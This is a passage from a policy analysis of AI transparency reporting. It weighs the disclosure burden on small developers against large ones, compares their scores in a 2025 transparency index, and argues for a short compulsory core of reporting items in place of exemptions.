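Filling in a form takes roughly the same amount of work whatever the size of the company. Suppose it takes one person ten weeks. That is about 1% of the staff's total working time for the year at a company with 20 employees, and about 0.004% at one with 5,000. The work is enough to put some companies off. One that declined to take part in the 2025 index said its team was too busy.

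But small companies can score well. Two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, came second and third. On the published scores, the six established technology companies averaged 41 and the seven start-ups 40. (Wan and colleagues give averages of 46.4 and 35.6, which don't match the published scores.) A company's willingness to answer seems to matter more than the staff time the form takes.

The usual remedy is to exempt developers below a certain level of compute or revenue, as the American state laws do for some duties. This makes sense if small developers build less dangerous models, but it may reduce voluntary disclosure. Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2019) found that when some companies have to disclose, unregulated companies make fewer voluntary disclosures, especially where the mandatory disclosures reveal more about the unregulated companies. The same could happen in AI if customers took large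 developers' reports as a guide to models in general and stopped asking small developers for their own.

A small developer's model may have quite different safeguards from a large competitor's, however, so the competitor's report would be a poor substitute for the small developer's own. If small developers had to report only the four items in the compulsory core, they would spend far less time than they would on all 100, and a developer that ran no risk tests would still have to say so.
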